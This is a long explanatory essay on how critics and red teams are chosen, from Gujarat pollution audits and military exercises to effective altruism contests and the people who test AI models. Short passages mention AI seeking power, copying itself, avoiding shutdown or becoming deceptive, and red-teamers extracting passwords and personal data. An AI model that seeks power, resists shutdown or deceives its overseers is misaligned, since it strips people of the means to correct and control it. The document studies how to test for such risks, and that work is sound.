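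- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

In the remaining factories, which kept the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings fell just below it. Under the new rules, the share of false readings was 23 percentage points lower, a reduction of about 80%. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. The dirtiest factories cut the most.

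Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more honestly when the factory hadn't hired them, so choosing more honest people can't explain the result. A critic who can find faults may keep quiet about them if the person with the faulty plan decides who gets the next contract.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Random assignment might do little if a factory could still bribe the auditor, and the repeated readings made bribery riskier. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and each has an independent 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that engineers will repeat at least one is 89%.

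The Gujarat system resembles the common arrangement in which a department picks and pays its own reviewers, and an AI developer that chooses its own evaluators has a similar conflict of interest. The problem is probably harder to fix in red teams than in pollution audits. Nobody can measure the soundness of a strategy the way an engineer can measure smoke from the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. A gentle critic also doesn't have to lie, only to leave a doubt out of the report. A commissioner could still ask a second critic to review a random fifth of the plan and see what the first one missed.

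### Independence and access

Military guidance on red teams treats selection as only part of the problem. The Defense Science Board thought most of the difficulty lay in balancing a red team's independence against its interaction with the plan's owners. A team that works too closely with them can become their ally or start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear, while one that stays too far away becomes, in the board's phrase, "just another sideline critic". Micah Zenko's book on red teams similarly advises that critics be independent of the organisation but know how it works.

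Jasper Welch, a member of that task force, had sat on Team B's advisory panel. John Foster, another member, had been on the small committee that found weaknesses in the estimates before the exercise began. The board counts alternative interpretations by a "team B" as a normal kind of red teaming. Welch and Foster's experience is useful, but they weren't neutral about whether such exercises work.

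Their best example of independence is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in the country's missile submarines since the early 1970s. It has steady funding, access to submarine details, and freedom to criticise. It reports to a senior official who can order changes but doesn't manage the submarine programme. Such an official has less reason to pick gentle critics, because any faults they find are in someone else's work.

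A red team's access to information can decide its result as surely as its membership can. Team B wanted to assess Soviet efforts to track American submarines, but the US Navy wouldn't release its data to the team or the CIA. Critics who lack the facts have to argue from what they can't rule out, so their existing opinions have more influence.

A commissioner can also appoint a strong opponent and then restrict what they may do. In 2002 the US military ran a war game called Millennium Challenge, which it described as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom to act. The opposing force's commander complained, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the game was more of a demonstration because the organisers' arrangements prevented free play. Commissioners should put the red team's powers in writing before it starts, including which documents it can see and who can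 overrule it.

### How to share the choice

The simplest remedy is to let opponents of the plan nominate some of its critics. After Team B, the Senate committee recommended "broadly representative" expert groups but didn't say who should decide what counts as representative. Nomination gives part of that decision to people who don't want to protect the plan. It works badly if the commissioner picks the nominators from one camp, as the advisory board might have done. For an intelligence estimate, the commissioner should ask both people who think it too alarming and people who think it too relaxed for nominations.

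Giving each side a veto would probably produce a worse red team. The plan's owners would strike out the toughest critics and its opponents would strike out the gentlest, which might leave the people with the least to say. A red team doesn't have to agree on a verdict, so it can include members whom one side dislikes.

Random selection is better at producing an honest verdict. The Red Team Challenge drew one critic for each subject at random from the people who had applied. Somebody still has to decide who may enter the draw, and a biased list will produce a biased panel. Random selection is also bad at including rare views. If 10% of qualified critics hold a view that would reveal an important fault, a random team of five has a 59% chance of including none of them. A sensible compromise is to nominate two of the five critics and draw the other three at random. Readers should then give more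 weight to the verdict of the three randomly chosen critics, and check the arguments of all five.

A shared fund can remove a critic's incentive to write gentle reports in the hope of winning the next contract. Several charities could pay into one fund each year and let its manager assign their reviewers. This is harder for a single organisation, but it can pay a flat fee in advance and promise not to rehire the same critic for a few years. That promise is unlikely to be enough without some check on the critic's work, since the rotation rule in Gujarat failed under the old system.

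An arbiter is especially important when the critics come from one side. Team B had none, and its meetings with the agencies' analysts ended with little agreement on the broad questions. The US Missile Defense Agency used a "white team" to make sure its red team and the system's designers exchanged information properly, though the Defense Science Board doesn't report how well this worked. The commissioner shouldn't choose the arbiter alone, for the same reason they shouldn't choose all the critics. The two sides could agree on the arbiter before the red team begins, when neither knows which findings it will have to defend. Contests for criticism need the same care in choosing their judges.

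A commissioner can also order several reviews and show people only the most favorable one. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw and each review has a 60% chance of finding it. A commissioner who orders three independent reviews has a 78% chance of getting at least one that misses the flaw. This tactic fails if every critic has the right to publish, or if the commissioner must announce each review when it starts.

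The military would object that publication makes people less frank. The Defense Science Board lists leaks among the main causes of red team failure, and the Senate committee thought the Team B leaks had reduced the value of the exercise by giving the public a garbled and one-sided version of it. An agreed publication date might prevent some leaks, since critics who know their report will come out have less reason to leak it. The commissioner could remove real secrets but should list what they removed, and should have no power to change the conclusions. Even this much disclosure may be too much for a nuclear estimate.

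*Doing EA Better* goes further and proposes taking the choice of critics away from the commissioner. In the extract *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, it suggests that effective altruists create a "counter foundation" within a year to do investigative journalism and "counter research" on the movement and on other philanthropic institutions. Independent people would run the foundation and raise its donations, with a "floor" that rises in proportion to the movement's other spending. The idea goes back to a list of reforms by Zoe Cremer, though the essay notes that its versions of her proposals may not match her views. The essay marks this as one of its less certain proposals.

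The floor is the cleverest part because a funder couldn't cut the budget after an embarrassing report without breaking a public rule. If a funder that gives away $200 million a year had to contribute 0.5%, the counter-foundation would get $1 million, enough for about five researchers at $200,000 each. But if the large funders pay for the floor, the foundation still depends on them to keep their promise. If it relies on its own donors instead, it may come to depend on people who dislike the movement and enjoy reading about its failures.

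A permanent body of critics would also have a reason to keep finding faults, because its staff would look unnecessary if they reported that everything was fine. Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit faces a version of this problem. The foundation would therefore need an arbiter as much as any other red team does. It would also need a way to choose staff that didn't hand the job to a different faction. It could fill some posts by open application and ask the movement's defenders to nominate people for a few of the others.

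As an easier step, the same essay suggests that an organisation publicly state, before it commissions research, how it will respond to each conclusion the research might reach. If the commissioner can't name any finding that would change the plan, there is little point in hiring critics. If only one possible finding would lead to action, outsiders can check whether the commissioner has picked the people most likely to report it.

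## What did paid criticism of effective altruism and AI risk arguments produce?

Effective altruists have paid for criticism of their own ideas several times since 2021, through contests, commissioned reviews and an organised debate between forecasters. None was a controlled experiment, but they give some idea of what critics submit when money is offered, which criticisms the movement rewards, and whether anybody changes a plan afterwards.

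### The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest

The contest with the most entries opened in June 2022. In *Announcing a contest*, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) invited anyone, member or not, to criticise the movement's ideas or organisations by 1 September. They offered prizes of $20,000, $5,000 and $1,000, and said they might pay a further $100,000 for work likely to cause "a very significant course adjustment". Entrants could stay anonymous. The money came from a grant programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange.

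The ten original judges included two employees and a board member of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, and the chief of staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the movement's largest funders. The others included a pseudonymous blogger, a law student and two doctoral students in AI. At least two judges read each entry, nobody had a veto, and judges were supposed to stand aside if they had a conflict of interest. One judge later stepped down and two more joined.

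The contest drew 341 entries. The organisers disqualified about 45, mostly for being written too early, and gave $120,000 to 31 of the rest. That's about one in ten, and about $405 per eligible entry. If those entries took 20 hours each on average, the movement got almost 6,000 hours of criticism for about $20 an hour.

Nobody seems to have won the $100,000 prize. The top awards came to $65,000, seven runners-up shared $35,000, and 20 honourable mentions shared $20,000, which accounts for all the money. So the judges thought none of the entries they read was likely to change the movement's course very much.

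### What won

Alex Bates won $25,000 for two related entries about GiveWell. Bates rebuilt GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model and criticised GiveWell for using a single best guess for each input. Health economists usually try a range of plausible values to see how much the result changes. The judges admired the work but weren't sure it should change which charities GiveWell recommends.

Bates, a self-described relative outsider, succeeded much as many InnoCentive winners did, by applying a method that was already standard elsewhere. Before writing, Bates asked on the EA Forum whether GiveWell's model was a fair example of the movement's best work. Asking took very little effort and avoided the most common complaint about outsiders, that they attack views nobody holds.

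Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a review of Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report, which many people in the movement relied on to estimate when AI would transform the world. Cotra compared the computing power needed to train such an AI with various biological quantities. One was all the computation evolution performed in producing human brains, which she used as a kind of upper limit.

Lin objected that computing power alone isn't enough to repeat what evolution did. A programmer would also have to specify a set of designs that includes a working one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knew how to do that. If she was right, evolution's computing power doesn't give a reliable upper limit. She also questioned whether the AI designs of 2022 would become generally intelligent if developers just made them larger.

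A reader pointed out that Lin's technical section covered only feedforward networks, a simple design in which information flows one way. Lin agreed that her argument didn't rule out other designs and said she hadn't meant it to. At least one judge became less convinced by the evolutionary comparison after reading her. The panel's main complaint was that she had weakened an estimate without offering decision-makers a replacement.

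The third top award, also $20,000, went to Lukas Gloor for an essay on population ethics, the study of how to value lives that may or may not come to exist. Gloor began with what individuals owe each other, rather than with the question philosophers usually ask first, which is which outcomes are objectively better. He proposed a minimal morality of roughly "don't be a jerk" and left much of the rest to personal choice.

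Three of the seven runners-up examined particular organisations:

- Nuño Sempere estimated that Open Philanthropy's $200 million of grants for criminal justice reform did less good than its grants for global health.
- An anonymous critic listed failures at the Centre for Effective Altruism, including understaffed projects that nobody had properly evaluated.
- Another anonymous critic argued that Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal welfare charities, communicated poorly and undervalued welfare reforms.

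An honourable mention on deworming produced the clearest practical result. It argued that GiveWell had ignored how the benefits of treating children for worms fade over time. GiveWell's Alex Cohen agreed that the model should take more account of this, and estimated that doing so earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants. Even the lower figure is more than 16 times the contest's prize money. However, the judges worried that the critics had overestimated the fading.

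Another honourable mention warned that the movement encouraged people to become vegan without telling them enough about nutrition. Its author then got a grant to investigate this by testing vegans for deficiencies, giving them supplements and testing them again. In an early update, only one vegan's results were back.

Prizes were only a rough guide to influence. "Bad Omens in Current Community Building", written by someone who had looked at the movement and decided not to join, narrowly missed a prize. One judge thought it had been "robbed", and a reader said it had changed their mind more than any other post on the subject.

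### Shallow and deep critiques

*Doing EA Better*, an anonymous call for reform, predicts that criticism contests will produce mostly shallow critiques, meaning technical adjustments in the movement's own vocabulary, such as a proposal to rate some intervention 12% higher. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, by the same writers, adds that deep critiques are more likely than shallow ones to criticise powerful people, sound like an outsider's work, and be political.

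This definition mixes how basic a criticism is with who wrote it and how it sounds. Gloor's essay challenges the foundations of a subject in language that members find comfortable. A rude blog post about a spreadsheet error would be shallow in content but deep in tone. If the movement rejects rude posts about fundamentals, the distinction doesn't reveal whether the reason was their tone or their content.

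In *How Democratic Is Effective Altruism*, Vandaele (2025) shared on the EA Forum an essay by Bob Jacobs, who used to be closely involved in the movement. Jacobs accepted that effective altruists engage with a lot of criticism, but thought the contest looked less impressive given which entries won and lost. A commenter called Yarrow went through the list and found only four winners that criticised effective altruism itself. Yarrow meant criticism that a sceptical outsider might write, or that could make a member think less of the movement or leave.

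The four entries that met Yarrow's test were by Tyler Alterman and Michael Nielsen, who won $5,000 each, and Abraham Rowe and a writer called Helen, who won $1,000 each. Together they won $12,000, or 10% of the money. But Yarrow's test is strict. Adding Gloor's essay, which would change what many members think they ought to do, raises the share to 27%. Adding the critiques of the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy, two of the most powerful institutions in the movement, raises it to 35%.

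These percentages don't show that the judges were biased, because nobody has published a similar count of the losing entries. If about 13% of the eligible entries were deep by Yarrow's standard, a neutral panel would have chosen four deep winners out of 31. The organisers decided not to publish a list of finalists because they hadn't checked those entries enough to promote them. Anyone could settle this part of the argument by classifying all the entries, preferably without knowing which had won.

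The contest may also have discouraged people from submitting deep critiques. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued this in an entry about the contest itself. He listed 21 assumptions that he thought effective altruists take for granted, such as utilitarianism, the importance of quantifying things, and the idea that people should plan their lives around their impact. He thought the announcement implied, mostly through its tone, that critics should not question these assumptions.

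Mowshowitz's best evidence was the judging criteria. The organisers wanted to reward whatever changed their minds about something important, but they also said they would look for criticism that was constructive, focused and relevant to action. Mowshowitz objected that asking critics for a solution is a common way to stop people reporting a problem. He would have judged entries only on whether they changed minds. He still praised the organisers for running a contest at all and for paying for public criticism.

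The judges' comments on the winners partly support him. They marked down Nielsen for not proposing an alternative to effective altruism, Alterman for vague recommendations, and Lin for not being more helpful to decision-makers. One judge suspected that the entries that questioned the foundations most tended to make the least crisp recommendations, since both take a lot of work. If so, a criterion that rewards recommendations puts deep critiques at a disadvantage, even when the judges have nothing against such critiques.

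Nielsen, Alterman and Mowshowitz all won money, with Mowshowitz's essay receiving $1,000 from the panel it criticised. Many of the judges disagreed with him. One judge who was impressed by his list of 21 assumptions thought it was wrong about only two, which is surprisingly few for a hostile description. The episode suggests the movement was willing to pay for deep criticism but had designed a contest that was better at attracting other kinds of entries.

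A commissioner could avoid this problem by offering two prizes, one for the best correction that an organisation can act on this year, and one for the strongest objection to a basic assumption, which wouldn't need to include recommendations. Any panel would find it hard to compare a spreadsheet error with a flaw in a moral theory, and the organisers admitted they were less confident about comparisons between different types of entry.

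### What the judges thought of the critics

A judge who read 170 entries thought the contest had produced dozens of new points, but that most entrants repeated old ones, some dating from 2011. The judge thought critics might keep making the same points because the movement never deals with them, or because they don't read earlier criticism. The organisers planned a public "bug tracker" of criticisms and responses to help show which explanation was right. It's a good idea, because a critic could look up an objection and see whether anyone had answered it, fixed the problem or done neither.

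The same judge thought nearly all the academic papers in the contest attacked an outdated version of the movement. Some treated a refutation of the philosopher Peter Singer's 2009 case for giving to the global poor as a refutation of effective altruism, although much of the movement had since turned to the long-term future. One exception showed a close knowledge of the current arguments while taking a very different view, so academics can write good criticism despite their distance from the movement.

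Many other suggestions would have made effective altruism more like an ordinary charity network. Adopting whatever most critics agree on is therefore risky. Outsiders tend to share the conventional view, so they will often agree on advice to become more conventional, whether or not the unconventional view is right.

The judge also argued that fundamental criticism changes people's minds slowly. Readers notice a problem slightly more the next time it comes up, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten who started it. As an example, the judge recalled that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers advice organisation, argued with some Marxists in 2012 and ended up closer to them than people would expect.

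This is plausible, but it's also convenient for a judge who wasn't persuaded, because it means neither the contest nor the entries were at fault. A panel could check this fairly easily by recording its members' views on ten basic questions before a contest and again three years later, and comparing them with the views of similar people who hadn't read the entries. Without such records, nobody can tell whether a contest changed minds slowly or failed.

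Another judge, who described their views as non-consequentialist and left-wing, read fewer entries and had different favourites. One was an entry on demographics and power in the movement, which questioned how GiveWell weighs benefits such as saving a life and raising an income against each other. It won nothing, but this judge thought it should have won at least $5,000. The judge would have liked more well-informed criticism from socialists and anarchists, and noticed that the movement's loudest online critics hadn't entered, though people who want a movement to disappear have little reason to help it improve.

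Nielsen had suggested adding a second panel of people strongly opposed to effective altruism, and this judge repeated the suggestion. The movement could learn a lot from comparing the two panels' choices, even though a hostile panel would probably reward some bad arguments because it liked their conclusions. If each panel picked 31 of the 296 eligible entries at random, they would agree on only about three. If friendly and hostile judges agreed on 15, those entries would probably be good by almost anyone's standards. Entries that only the hostile panel chose would be the best place to look for faults that members can't see.

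### The entry about Sam Bankman-Fried

On 31 August 2022, the day before the deadline, a pseudonymous writer with no connection to effective altruism published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. The writer argued that the movement's dependence on a few very rich donors gave it reasons to avoid awkward questions about them. The main example was Bankman-Fried. 80,000 Hours had praised him as a model for others while receiving his money, and had presented his donations as admirable without mentioning that they created a conflict of interest.

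The writer warned that a scandal involving Bankman-Fried would also hurt the movement. FTX collapsed that November. The entry had won nothing. One judge later mentioned having been unsure about it, because it raised an important risk but made some claims the judge didn't accept.

This looks worse for the judges than it was, especially since Bankman-Fried's fund was paying for the prizes. The writer argued that conflicts of interest need managing whether or not they have done any harm yet, and didn't predict that FTX would fail or accuse it of fraud. The argument would have been just as good if FTX had been an honest company.

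One lucky prediction among 341 entries also isn't surprising. Suppose 60 of them each warned about a different disaster, and each disaster had a 2% chance of happening within a few months. The chance that at least one would happen is 70%. Afterward, people would remember the critic who was right and forget the other 59. So this case can't show that the judges were bad at picking out important warnings, or that outsiders are good at making them.

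It also can't show that the funding affected the decision. Judges could have rejected the entry because it relied on general principles and gave little evidence about FTX, or because other entries were better. But a panel paid by Bankman-Fried's fund was poorly placed to reassure anyone that the funding had no effect. Standing aside didn't solve the problem, since every judge depended on the same money for the contest. The organisers could have sent the entry to someone with no connection to the movement or its funders.

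The case does show that someone with no special access could get the information, since the writer used published articles and public facts about the donations. Members could have reached the same conclusion, but had more to lose by publishing it. The reformers point out in *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* that the writer stayed anonymous for fear of damage to their career, and that another person deleted a comment listing reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried because it got so many downvotes.

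The rules probably made such criticism less likely. Vaintrob and colleagues advised entrants not to criticise a specific person's actions or motives, especially without asking the person first. This is sensible when hundreds of amateurs are competing for money, because a false accusation could do a lot of harm. But in 2022 the conduct of one person was among the largest risks the movement faced. The organisers did suggest taking complaints about individuals to a private channel run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, but an independent investigator would have been a better choice for complaints about the movement's own donors.

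A prize might not have changed much. The organisers announced the winners only weeks before FTX failed, and an honourable mention would have been one of 20. One commenter later thought a forecasting contest would have worked better, because entrants would have had to say which disasters were likely. Such a contest might have drawn attention to the risk of a donor collapsing, but forecasters can't easily estimate the chance of a fraud that nobody has thought to ask about.

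### *Democratising Risk* and the fear of losing funding

The best-known story about the downsides of criticism comes from Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In their 2021 paper, *Democratising Risk*, they argued that researchers' methods for studying existential risk weren't yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

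Their target is clearer in a later version of the paper, the book chapter *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). In this deep critique, they object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of enormous future value, not simply as human extinction. They think this definition depends on utilitarian and transhumanist assumptions that most people don't share, and that a small group shouldn't use it to make decisions for humanity.

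Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. People disagreed about whether the two should publish it, whether funders would stop supporting them and their institutions, and whether the researchers they criticised would be upset. The reformers add that the dispute caused significant conflict at the Cambridge centre for much of 2021.

Other people remember this differently. In the discussion under Vandaele's post, the commenter Larks complained that Jacobs had left out the simplest explanation, that the paper wasn't very good. In that case it would be reasonable to advise against publishing it, to expect less from its authors' future work, and to be annoyed at being its target. Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, liked Jacobs's essay but thought it made the episode look more one-sided than it was.

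The two accounts could both be partly true, since readers could have thought the paper was weak and also worried about how funders would react. Bad reviews are normal, but advice to hold back a paper because it might offend a funder would be a problem even if the paper was bad. Cremer's account is first-hand evidence that people discussed this, but not that any funder asked for it or punished anyone. Without the original messages, an outsider can't tell how common the worry was.

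People can also censor themselves even when funders would never retaliate. Suppose a researcher thinks there's a 50% chance of offending any particular funder. If three funders decide independently, the chance of offending all three is 12.5%. If the three talk to each other and always agree, it's 50%. The reformers describe funders as a small, close group of people with similar backgrounds, so an anxious researcher would reasonably expect the chance to be closer to 50%.

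The contest gives mixed evidence on this fear. Of the three runners-up who examined organisations, two hid their names. But both got their money, and Sempere, who criticised Open Philanthropy under his own name, also won. One person commented much later that they had wanted to submit a fundamental critique in 2022, but hadn't been sure it would be welcome and had found the task overwhelming. There is no record of how many others decided not to enter for the same reasons.

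### Paying for challenges to one set of beliefs

GiveWell ran its own Change Our Mind Contest at about the same time, asking only for criticism of its cost-effectiveness analyses, and accepted entries from the larger contest. The two $20,000 first prizes went to an essay on how GiveWell handled uncertainty and a critique of its estimates for water treatment. Bates had also won with an essay on uncertainty, so two panels independently rewarded the same complaint, which is better evidence of a real weakness than either prize alone.

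A narrow contest has advantages. GiveWell publishes its models, so critics can check individual numbers, and its staff know who would have to act on a correction. Even so, GiveWell warned entrants that it might not have time to publish full responses. Critics also had to work within its basic approach, so the contest would have been a poor way to find out whether charities should be chosen by estimating their cost-effectiveness.

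In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a more ambitious contest, asking for new considerations about when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It was already spending money on the assumption that both questions were urgent. Six of the 135 entries won prizes totaling $225,000.

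Most of the winners thought the danger was smaller or further away than people at Open Philanthropy tended to believe. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets weren't pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is not evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI abilities that safety measures fail to keep up with. David Wheaton won $37,500 for arguing that AI systems have less than a 1% chance of becoming deceptive by default. Bates won again, receiving $25,000 for applying uncertainty analysis to AI forecasts.

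These are much closer to deep critiques than most of the 2022 winners, since a funder who accepted them all might move a lot of money out of AI safety. They are also evidence that the movement's funders are willing to pay people who disagree with them. But the winners wrote about probabilities and timelines in terms the judges already used, so the contest still doesn't show how a funder would treat somebody who rejected those terms.

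Schukraft says that the judges didn't endorse every conclusion, that they liked some entries for stating a view clearly even when they rejected it, and that another panel could reasonably have picked different winners. He doesn't mention any grant or probability that changed. That omission matters because Open Philanthropy ran the contest to find considerations that could affect its views. It would have been more useful to publish the judges' probabilities from before and after they read the entries.

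Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views on AI came from outside the contest. It gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) debated threats to humanity. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the median AI expert. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but in December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

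### One argument, six premises

Open Philanthropy had also commissioned reviews of a single argument. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, who worked there, wrote a report on the risk that AI systems would seek power against their developers' wishes. He split the argument into six premises about events before 2070, and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
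|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI that can plan and act strategically | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build safe versions than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

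Multiplying the six gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The reviewers included philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, and they disagreed widely. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%. Open Philanthropy clearly hadn't picked only reviewers who would find the risk low, or only those who would find it high.

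Some of the spread comes from multiplying the probabilities. A reviewer who made each of Carlsmith's six probabilities a third lower would get about 0.45%, and one who set all six at 95% would get about 74%. Ordinary disagreements about each step can therefore produce very different totals. Splitting up the argument lets readers see which steps reviewers disagree about, so a commissioner can ask for more work on those. But a reviewer who thinks the six premises are the wrong way to look at the problem has no obvious place to say so.

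Open Philanthropy later had superforecasters review the same report, and their typical estimate was much lower than Carlsmith's. They had strong general forecasting records but less background in AI than many of the first reviewers. Neither group's estimates can be checked yet, because the question is about 2070. The reviews are useful mainly because they show how much informed people disagree, which a reader who had seen only Carlsmith's 5% could easily have underestimated.

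### Putting sceptics and worriers together

Critics who write reviews might come to agree with the people they criticise if they talked for long enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI risk and half sceptical. All of the concerned group were experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

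At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the concerned group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen to 0.12%.

This is disappointing for anyone who hopes that paying sincere dissenters for enough of their time will lead them to persuade each other. But the project did clarify what they disagreed on. Participants looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and whose answers ought to bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point, or roughly 5% of it.

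The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed much more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing. The median concerned participant gave 40%. So a good part of their disagreement was about how soon the harm would come. Neither side would have learned this from comparing 25% with 0.1%.

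The design can't show whether superforecasters were less worried because they forecast better or because they knew less about AI, since almost everyone who differed in opinion also differed in background. A future project could recruit some sceptical AI researchers and some worried superforecasters to help separate the effect of expertise from that of the original opinion.

### Full-time critics

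These projects came in waves, and most of the critics went back to other work afterwards. In 2026 a post on the EA Forum proposed a permanent alternative, in which full-time red teamers would examine the movement's priorities, culture and philosophical assumptions. They would also talk to outside critics, such as Thorstad and the economist Tyler Cowen, and turn their strongest objections into advice for organisations. The proposal is based on a hunch that adding a thoughtful contrarian is often more useful than adding another person who agrees.

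Unlike a contest, a permanent team could check a year later whether GiveWell had changed its model, or keep pressing an organisation that had promised to reply. But it would provide far fewer hours for the same money. The 2022 prizes would have paid for one full-time critic at $120,000 a year, who would work about 2,000 hours, while the entrants worked perhaps 6,000. Many entrants, however, spent some of that time independently rediscovering the same points.

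The weak part of the proposal is its payment scheme, under which red teamers would earn "finder's fees" for criticisms that somebody judged honest, good and relevant to decisions. Another user argued in a reply that this would be much harder to run fairly than a single contest. Critics who lived on the fees would study the judges' past decisions to learn what they liked, and write more of that.

This objection seems right. Someone entering a single contest can risk annoying the judges, since the most they can lose is one prize, but someone who needs a fee every month can't. The result could be a profession of shallow critics who know how much disagreement the movement will pay for. A fixed salary for two or three years would give them more freedom, as long as the organisations they criticised couldn't decide whether to renew it.

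The reply also expressed doubt that there are shortcuts to changing a movement's philosophy, because any belief worth challenging is one that many people hold strongly. Salaried critics would at least be around for the three years that the contest judge thought fundamental criticism needs. Funding known critics for a year, as the reformers suggested, would be a cheaper first test. A funder could pay a known critic and a capable member with no strong objections to each spend a year examining the same strategy, then have an arbiter compare the reports without knowing who wrote which.

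## Who tests AI models, and does it matter who they are?

The critics in those projects examined arguments about AI. Developers also recruit people to attack the models themselves, and these testers can usually show the developer the exact conversation where a model misbehaved.

A developer's own employees usually see a new model first. The developer may then bring in specialists under contract, crowdworkers, members of the public at events such as DEF CON, and third-party evaluators such as the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. Developers also use language models to attack other language models, although the software that classifies the replies may detect only the kinds of offensive content in its training data.

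### How OpenAI picks outside testers

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company has chosen outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. OpenAI's staff generally decide first which risks to examine, based on early test results and their guesses about what the new model can do. They then look for people who know about those risks. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and whether the model would seek power. For DALL-E 3, the priorities were mostly misleading images and bias.

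Because insiders set the agenda before the outsiders arrive, a risk that nobody at the company has thought of probably won't have an expert assigned to it. OpenAI partly makes up for this by letting the experts suggest other risks and by giving some testers open-ended instructions. Testing of GPT-4o's speech, for example, revealed that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

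The developer also decides which version of the model to share. Testers can learn what the model is capable of from an early version without safeguards, but many of the faults they report may be gone before release. With a finished version, they can assess the safeguards more accurately, but the developer has less time to fix them. Even an expert's accurate report can therefore be almost useless if the developer shared the wrong version.

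### Who tests affects what they test

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and his colleagues, compares six exercises that tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the models at DEF CON. Crowdworkers and DEF CON participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and each person at DEF CON could do only one task. Two of the other exercises lasted six or seven months.

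People with little time picked attacks that were quick to carry out. Some kept returning to the same kind of harm because they knew it worked, so more complicated attacks may have gone untested. Hand-picked experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had more time, and some had versions of the model without safeguards, so the comparison can't show how much their expertise mattered. A crowd with plenty of time and freedom would help separate these explanations, but none of the six exercises used one.

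The instructions testers receive also affect what they find. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, used software to sort conversations from three testing projects into 20 topics. Many of STAR's own testers had instructions to provoke stereotypes or hate speech, and about 42% of their conversations fell into the two topics on racial and gender bias. The share was about 6% for Anthropic's crowdworkers and 3% for the DEF CON volunteers, who had more open-ended instructions. The volunteers more often tried to extract passwords and personal data.

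The study also included real conversations that users had flagged because a model did something they didn't want. Two topics, advice and a mixture of software and images, made up about 44% of these, but only about 1% of the conversations in each testing project. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that testers missed serious harms, because users may flag an answer just for being useless, and the projects used different models. Still, developers shouldn't assume that professional attackers will find the problems that ordinary customers will have.

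Testers found problems in all six exercises that Feffer's group examined, but none led a developer to withhold a model. The sample may exaggerate this pattern, because the researchers relied on public reports, and a developer that cancelled a model might never have written one. The developers proposed or made fixes, but often published too little for anyone else to tell whether the fixes worked.

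*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* suggests that conflicting interests may keep internal teams from ever recommending that a release be blocked. External teams may be more willing to recommend it but usually have no power to block a release. A mixed team could help, especially if the developer had to publish the team's recommendations and its own response. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the team found nothing alarming, kept quiet or was overruled.

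### Do testers need to belong to the group at risk?

In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released 38,961 attacks, the largest early public collection. According to Weidinger and colleagues' summary of that study and a similar one from Google, most of the testers were white, heterosexual and not disabled, and men often outnumbered women. The people judging whether an attack had succeeded also disagreed a lot.

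Such testers could have missed harms to other groups because they didn't know which stereotypes to try, or because they saw a harmful answer and thought it was fine. The DeepMind study tested both possibilities in January 2024. In it, 313 people in the United States held and judged 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. About 56% of the participants were women, 55% were white and 24% were Black.

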